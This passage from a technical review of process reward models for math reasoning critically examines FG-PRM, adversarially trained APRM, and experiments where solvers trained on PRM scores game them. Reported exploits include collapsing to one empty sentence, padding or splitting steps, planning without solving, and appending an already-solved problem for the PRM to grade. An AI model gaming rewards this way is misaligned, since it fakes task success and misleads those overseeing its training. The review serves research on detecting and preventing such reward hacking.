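FG-PRM's lead over the ordinary PRM is five problems on GSM8K and four on MATH. Each figure is a mean over three sets of samples, which reduces the noise from the candidates but not from the choice of problems. The significance tests compare the verifiers only with the majority vote. A PRM trained on the full 400,000 Math-Shepherd examples scored 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.56 on MATH, so 12,000 injected errors seem to train a PRM at least as well as a far larger set of Monte Carlo labels.

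The contribution of each detector is harder to determine. With Llama-3-8B as the base, removing the calculation detector lowered the score by 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, the largest drops, while removing the instruction detector lowered it by 1 and 2. On GSM8K, the drops for the six detectors add up to 16 points, but FG-PRM beat the majority vote by only 5. This could happen if the detectors work only in combination, but with 100 problems, chance probably explains some of the difference.

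The rule for combining the scores is also questionable. Each detector gives a step +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and the trajectory score is the sum over all detectors and all steps:

R = Σ (over 6 types) Σ (over steps) of ±1

A clean five-step solution scores 5 × 6 = 30. A six-step solution with one flagged error scores 35 − 1 = 34, so it ranks higher. The rule does little harm when the candidates are about equally long, but when their lengths differ, an extra step can raise the score by more than a detected error lowers it.

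The team also tried a single model with seven outputs, one for each type and one for "no error". Its average F1 on injected errors was 0.450, compared with 0.499 for the separate detectors, and it tended to predict "no error". Li and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced training data, and Agrawal gives the same explanation for PRMs in general.

### Errors or handwriting?

In FG-PRM's training data, the correct steps come from existing solutions and all the wrong ones come from Llama-3-70B. A detector could therefore do well in training by recognising Llama's prose. Testing on held-back injected errors wouldn't expose this, because the test data has the same two sources. Li and colleagues also found that verifiers trained on GSM8K errors did nearly as well on MATH as those trained on MATH errors, but Llama wrote the errors in both sets. Chi and Wang's symbolic chains avoid this problem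 because one language model phrases both the correct and the faulty version.

FG-PRM beat the majority vote in the best-of-64 test, which counts against the simplest form of this worry. Llama-3-70B wrote all the candidates, so a detector that only recognised that model's style would have penalised them all alike and picked close to randomly.

The natural errors provide more direct evidence, since GPT-3.5 made them without being told to. FG-PRM's average F1 fell only from 0.499 to 0.484, and most of that drop came from fabrications. Claude's average barely changed and GPT-3.5's rose by 0.02, although GPT-3.5 may have benefited from judging its own solutions. The detectors appear to have learned something about errors beyond Llama's habits, since otherwise their scores should have fallen sharply. But they don't appear to have learned very much, because an F1 near 0.5 is low on either test.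 The natural test is also small, with 50 annotated solutions for each error type.

### A generator that learns along with the grader

Fixed training data has a further limit, because once a PRM has learned to catch the errors in it, they have little left to teach. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, replace the fixed collection with a second model that keeps learning. This generator takes a correct step from a MATH solution and rewrites it. The PRM reads the question, the solution so far and the rewritten step, and judges the step correct or incorrect. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B and train in turns by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

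| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | PRM's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | +1 | 0 |
| Right | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The PRM earns a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong verdict. The generator earns a point only for a wrong step that the PRM accepts. It loses a point whenever its step is still right, which discourages harmless rewording. If it changes Jeff's first step to 3 + 3 = 7 and the PRM rejects that, the generator scores zero, which encourages subtler errors.

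Half of the PRM's training steps are unaltered correct steps, and half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions are included so that the PRM can still detect cruder errors. Two extra terms in the objectives keep each model close to its starting point and its output varied, since a generator that found one successful error might otherwise keep repeating it. Juneja and colleagues call the resulting PRM APRM.

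They also offer a proof that the training converges at a steady rate to an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They assume that because the extra terms make the game well behaved for each player separately, they also make the whole game well behaved. That follows when one player's gain is always the other's loss, but here the rewards don't cancel, so the extra terms must also be strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players. They don't check this in the proof. They concede in a footnote that even if an equilibrium exists, training real networks may not find it.

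### Deciding whether a generated step is wrong

The rewards depend on whether each rewritten step is wrong, which a program decides without using a language model as judge. The program first requires the new step to be similar to the original in length and wording, but not identical. If it can extract a formula, it tests whether the new step is algebraically or numerically equivalent to the original. It also checks for forbidden operations such as division by zero, theorems whose conditions don't hold, inconsistent units, and changes to names, numbers and variables. Juneja and colleagues don't explain how a program can check a theorem's conditions when the step is written in ordinary prose.

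A step can differ from the original and still be true. In the second step, Jeff makes the trip 5 times, for 6 × 5 = 30 miles. A rewritten version might instead say he travels 3 × 5 = 15 miles each way. This is also correct, but an equivalence test could label it wrong because 15 doesn't equal 30. The PRM would then earn a point for rejecting a true step. Li and colleagues checked 300 of their injections by hand, but Juneja and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the program's labels.

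They illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

- After 500 training steps, the generator claims that there are three odd numbers but lists only 1 and 3.
- After 1,000, it doubles every number after an odd roll, which misreads the question.
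- After 3,000, it works out both cases correctly, 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then takes the plain average, 1/4. An even roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

The first error contradicts itself within one line. The last contains no false sum or contradiction, so a PRM has to interpret the problem correctly to reject it. Few of the planted errors in earlier tests were of this type. But this is one chosen example, and the two later versions share so little wording with the printed original that they should have failed the program's similarity limits. Perhaps the generator was rewriting a different step, or the limits were looser than the paper states.

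Adversarial training directly addresses the risk that a PRM learns to recognise the error generator's writing habits instead of the errors. If the PRM starts rejecting steps because of a telltale phrase, like "Incorrectly substitute" in PRMBench, the generator gets more reward for avoiding that phrase, and the PRM has to rely on a better signal. A fixed set of errors can't adapt in this way. The limits on rewording also reduce the differences in style between correct and incorrect steps. Coverage remains a problem because the PRM trains only on errors that an 8-billion-parameter generator can write.

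### How much the competition adds

Juneja and colleagues evaluated APRM mainly by how well it guides other models. They tested four solvers from the GPT-OSS and Gemma families on MATH500, OlympiadBench, JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and two sets of American competition problems. Each solver could sample each step up to five times under the PRM's supervision. The strongest competing PRM was ReST-MCTS, whose labels come from a search through partial solutions. The table gives the mean percentage of correct answers across the five benchmarks.

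| Solver | ReST-MCTS | "Hard Neg." | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | not reported | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0 | not reported | 52.9 |

These means are recalculated from the individual results because several of the paper's averages don't match their rows. APRM leads ReST-MCTS by 2.3 percentage points, whereas the paper claims 3.4 and its printed averages would give 4.6. The paper also claims that, with Gemma-3-27B as the solver, ReST-MCTS falls 7.6 points behind Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, and takes this as a sign that PRMs trained on fixed data fail as solvers grow. The claim rests on a printed average of 72.6 that should be 79.9. With the right figure, ReST-MCTS is 2.2 points ahead.

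APRM scored on average 0.9 points below ReST-MCTS on MATH500, even though its training problems came from MATH. It gained 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. (The paper attributes a gain of 5.3 points to JEEBench, but an earlier draft of the passage, reproduced in its appendix, attributes it to OlympiadBench.) If the PRM had only memorised what faulty MATH steps look like, it would probably have gained more on MATH500 than on the other two benchmarks.

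The comparison most relevant to fixed synthetic errors is "Hard Neg.", which scores 3.3 points lower than APRM with one solver and 5.6 lower with the other. The name suggests a PRM trained on a fixed set of difficult wrong steps, but the paper never defines it, so the gain from letting the generator adapt is uncertain. A cleaner control would train the same PRM on the same number of errors from a generator frozen at the start.

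An experiment by Juneja and colleagues suggests that adaptation alone isn't enough. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, they removed the term that keeps the output varied and replaced the special optimiser they use to stabilise the competition. Average accuracy on MATH, JEEBench and OlympiadBench fell from 84.7 to 77.9 per cent, below the 81.3 per cent that ReST-MCTS reaches on the same three benchmarks. The generator was still learning in that version, so the advantage over fixed data depends on keeping the competition stable.

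The results on SciBench, a collection of university science problems, are harder to trust. With Gemma-3-12B, APRM scores 3.0 to 4.0 per cent higher than ReST-MCTS, in relative terms, in all ten subjects, from 10.4 against 10.0 in quantum chemistry to 78.4 against 76.1 in statistics. Gains on separate sets of questions would normally vary much more, and the paper doesn't comment on the pattern. Tree of Thoughts also beats APRM on SciBench, by 47.6 to 43.2 per cent overall.

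Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8 per cent on MATH500 when APRM supplied part of the training reward, compared with 83.0 per cent for ReST-MCTS and 80.0 per cent for a reward based only on final answers. The APRM reward adds up the scores of all the steps, as FG-PRM's trajectory score does.

### APRM on errors that nobody planted

The solvers make natural errors and come from different model families than the generator, so the gains in guided search are some evidence that APRM learned more than the patterns in the generator's errors. But these gains are measured only by final answers, which are weak evidence of a PRM's ability to locate errors.

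In a more direct test on human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, Juneja and colleagues report that APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the PRMs they compared. This is the best evidence in the paper that a PRM trained on generated errors can also detect natural ones. The test is limited to MATH, the source of APRM's training problems, so it doesn't show how well APRM finds errors in olympiad solutions. The paper has no *ProcessBench* results to compare with those of the Qwen PRMs.

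Results on individual cases are mixed. In one, a solution evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1, which amounts to dividing by zero. ReST-MCTS accepts this and APRM rejects it. The labelling program checks for division by zero at the point of evaluation, among other errors, so APRM may have been trained on many examples of it.

In another case, from chemistry, APRM flagged a sound pressure calculation for supposedly failing to convert centimetres to metres. The pressures in the printed solution show that the solver did convert. A column of 0.28 centimetres gives 26.9 pascals, and would give about 2,690 without the conversion. The only omission is that the text doesn't say h is now in metres, which a strict grader could object to.

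Juneja and colleagues also report that APRM tends to miss errors where a theorem is applied but its conditions don't hold. In one proof, the solver uses Jensen's inequality for a function that isn't concave over the whole range, and APRM accepts it. They suspect that the generator is too small to write convincing errors of this type, so the PRM is rarely trained on them. PRMs also had trouble detecting missing conditions in PRMBench.

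Their other example shows that such errors can be difficult for people too. The solver applies the alternating series test to the series with terms (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The test requires signs that alternate from term to term, but these signs change only at square numbers. The paper's comment correctly points this out, but then states that the series converges conditionally. It actually diverges, because the terms from one square number up to the next all have the same sign and add up to slightly more than 2 in size, so the running total keeps swinging up and down by more than 2.

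## A model trained on PRM scores, and solutions padded with extra steps

Tiwari and colleagues also tested what a language model learns when PRM scores are its only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general language model, by reinforcement learning on problems from AIME 2024. One run used scores from Skywork-1.5B, the smaller of the two Skywork PRMs, and the other used scores from Qwen-7B. They also tracked how many final answers were right, though this didn't affect the reward.

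With Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the solver gave the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

### Full marks for an empty sentence

A perfect step-correctness PRM would also have allowed the collapse in the Qwen run, even though it looks like the worse failure. The sentence contains no error, so r₁ = 1, and because it is the only step, the minimum rule gives R = 1 as well. A PRM scores each step without seeing later ones, so the score can't depend on whether the solution continues. The collapse therefore shows that the reward didn't require the solver to finish the problem, not that Qwen-7B misses errors.

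The experiments in *Stop Summation* used a different PRM trained on human labels and ended in much the same way. From about step 270, the solver learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores.

The training method helps to explain how one sentence can take over. Tiwari and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to a problem and compares each score with the group's average:

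advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven of eight responses attempt a hard problem, make a mistake and score 0.2, while the eighth stops after its opening sentence and scores 1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the one-sentence response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each attempt has an advantage of about −0.4. Once all eight responses are the same sentence, every advantage is zero and the scores no longer affect the solver's training.

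*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but that errors may stall or ruin training if they reward wrong responses that a solver can learn to produce, even if those responses are rare at first. Searches for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions worked on Skywork-1.5B but not on Qwen-7B, so a PRM can be easy to game in training even when such searches fail on it.

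### High scores for wrong answers

That explanation does not apply to Skywork-1.5B, which was trained so that its last scores estimate the chance of success. If 3 per cent of the solutions are right, those scores should average about 0.03, but they averaged more than 0.8.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence that the solver learned nothing useful, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and a small general model may have had little room to improve. A score of 3 to 4 per cent is about one problem. *Stop Summation*'s results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model of the same size, show how much this test can miss. Training used about 8,000 problems from MATH.

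| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500, per cent correct | AIME 2024, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.4 | 4 of 30 |
| PRM scores only | 75.2 | 4 of 30 |
| Right answers only | 74.2 | 3 of 30 |

The solver improved by almost 14 percentage points on MATH500 when it trained on PRM scores, but its AIME result didn't change. Rewarding right answers didn't help on AIME either. Tiwari and colleagues don't report an easier test or a comparison run with right answers as the reward, so their experiment can't show whether the solver got slightly better at mathematics, stayed the same or got worse.

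Their choice of problems may also have made gaming more likely. If nearly every attempt is wrong, the PRM has hardly any right solutions to favour, and differences in score mostly reflect something else. In *Stop Summation*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did learn from PRM scores before it began to game them. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 48.3 per cent, the same as with right answers as the reward. (The paper prints 49.3 for the PRM run, which doesn't match the individual results.)

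Gupta and Joshi list another study, however, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11 to 31.16 per cent when it was trained with a PRM as the reward.

### How much of the gain was wording?

To find out what Skywork-1.5B was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues used problems from AIME 2025, which the solver hadn't trained on. The solver's solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after. When the team reworded the trained solver's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472.

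- Gain from training: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395
- Loss from rewording: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169
- Share of the gain that depended on wording: 0.169 / 0.395 = 43 per cent

Tiwari and colleagues call the 43 per cent a style component and the remaining 0.226 a content component, but a gain that remains after rewording doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning. Rewording keeps the formulas, the order of the argument and the final answer, so a long, impressive-looking derivation would still look impressive. Accuracy on the training problems hardly rose, and the paper gives no accuracy for AIME 2025. The share of the gain that doesn't reflect better reasoning could therefore be well above 43 per cent.

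The share that depended on wording could be lower. The team reworded only the trained solver's solutions, so the calculation assumes that rewording wouldn't have changed the untrained solver's scores. The table shows the results if that assumption is wrong.

| Assumed effect on the untrained solver's solutions | Their score after rewording | Gain left after rewording | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
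| No change | 0.246 | 0.226 | 43% |
| A fall of 0.02 | 0.226 | 0.246 | 38% |
| The same proportional fall as after training | 0.181 | 0.291 | 26% |

The middle row uses Skywork-7B's average drop in score when Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions in PRM-BiasBench. The standard deviation there was 0.05, so the average loss of 0.169 after training is more than three standard deviations. This may be because the training run used a different PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nobody reported how rewording ordinary solutions affects that model's scores.

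The other possibility is that sensitivity to style appears only after the solver is trained on PRM scores. The wording of an ordinary solution has not been optimised for the PRM, so rewording it can raise the score as easily as lower it. Training keeps the wordings that score highest, so almost any change to them lowers the score. On this account, a PRM can appear insensitive to style in a test on ordinary solutions and still reward style heavily in training. Rewording the untrained solver's solutions and scoring them with Skywork-1.5B would help decide between the two explanations.

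### Extra steps that leave the answer alone

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested whether a solution's form alone can raise its score without any training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems. It then planted an error near the middle of half of the solutions and carried the error through to a wrong answer. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

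The team altered these solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. One printed example calculates a = 2 × 3 = 6 and b = 5 − 1 = 4, then adds them to get 10. The padded version inserts remarks such as "Let me restate: a is now defined." Another alteration reorders steps that don't depend on each other, and a third adds confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

The table gives the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value, and the correlation between score and correctness before and after padding.

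| PRM | Score rose: added steps | Score rose: new order | Score rose: confident phrases | Correlation before padding | Correlation after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 | 0.434 | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 0.395 | 0.302 |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 | 0.381 | 0.253 |
| Skywork | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 0.412 | 0.364 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.100 | 0.159 |

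Adding steps raised Qwen-7B's score by more than a tenth in almost half of the cases. This seems to contradict PRM-BiasBench, where making a step wordier changed Qwen-7B's score by only −0.01 on average. But PRM-BiasBench lengthened a step without adding new ones, and it took the minimum of Qwen-7B's step scores. Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and took the average, for every PRM. If a solution has k steps and someone inserts m more, and the scores of the old steps stay the same, the average changes by

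m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps)

The average therefore rises whenever the new steps score higher on average than the old ones. Jeff's carried-through error shows that this can happen even with a perfect step-correctness PRM. Step 1 has 3 + 3 = 7 and scores 0, step 2 has 7 × 5 = 35 and scores 1, and the average is 0.5. Adding two true remarks, that the job is 3 miles away and that he makes the trip 5 times a week, raises the average to 0.75 because both score 1, but leaves the minimum at 0.

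Much of the 47.6 per cent could therefore come from averaging, with no change in how Qwen-7B scores individual steps. Padding can also affect the minimum if an inserted remark changes the score of a later step, but a remark inserted after the lowest-scoring step cannot raise the minimum.

The training target may explain why padding raised Skywork's and Math-Shepherd's scores less often. Both estimate a solution's chance of success. Once a solution has gone wrong, a harmless remark doesn't improve that chance, so the remark should also score low. For Math-Shepherd, padding lowered the average score by 0.027. Shihab and colleagues don't compare the PRMs' training labels, so the DeepSeek PRM's high rate may have another cause.

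The percentages also depend on how a rise is measured. A score has to rise by a tenth of its starting value to count, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 counts, but solutions that Qwen-7B already scored above about 0.91 can't count because their scores would have to exceed 1. If the rises occurred only in solutions with planted errors, about 95 per cent of those solutions must have gained. Shihab and colleagues don't report the rate separately for right and wrong solutions, so this is only one possibility.

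The correlation between score and correctness is a better guide to the harm from padding than how often scores rose. Padding lowered it by 0.128 for Math-Shepherd and by 0.089 for Qwen-7B, although Qwen-7B's score rose in twice as many cases. On padded solutions, the correlation was still higher for Qwen-7B (0.345) than for Math-Shepherd (0.253).

The results for reordered steps are less reliable. In a sample of 500 altered solutions, human checkers rejected 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones, mostly because a step now came before something it depended on, but only 3.6 per cent of the padded ones. At that rate, reordering would spoil about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions, but the filter removed only 313 for any reason. Some of the drop in correlation may therefore be a correct response to broken reasoning.

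Wordiness may still matter in ways that PRM-BiasBench didn't capture. *CoLD* (2025), a method for removing length bias from PRMs, is based on the premise that redundant phrasing and wordy transitions correlate with high scores across solutions. PRM-BiasBench instead compared each solution's scores before and after rewording. Wordy solutions could score higher on average even if adding words to any one of them didn't change its score.

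### Solvers that learn to split and merge steps

A solver in training can discover padding for itself. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that explains its verdict on each step and then judges the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two kinds of verdict:

reward = 0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × overall verdict (1 or 0)

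A failed solution with three correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the solver splits the three correct steps into nine, it earns 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36 for the same mathematics. The solver learned to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward produced the lowest test accuracy of the four rewards the team compared.

Another formula had the opposite effect and led the solver to write the entire solution as a single step. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 if it was the only step.

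In *Stop Summation*, training on the sum of the step scores collapsed even sooner, at step 25, and by step 80 the solver's benchmark average had dropped from 39.5 to about 30 per cent. The solver learned to plan without solving, because planning steps scored well while steps that carried out the plan risked errors. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already described solvers that produced nonsense or needless steps when trained on PRM scores, and proposed limits on the rewards to prevent this.

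In one exploit from the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the solver ended its response with an unrelated problem it had already solved, rather than padding its argument. The PRM scored that problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a response only if it had a single answer section, one boxed result and nothing after it. With these checks, and with the overall verdict as the only reward, the solver's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent when it was trained on right answers. On the hardest tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it solved only one more problem each than with training on right answers, but it improved greatly on its starting point, going from one problem to nine on AIME 2024. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the gain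 depended on the PRM's verdicts.
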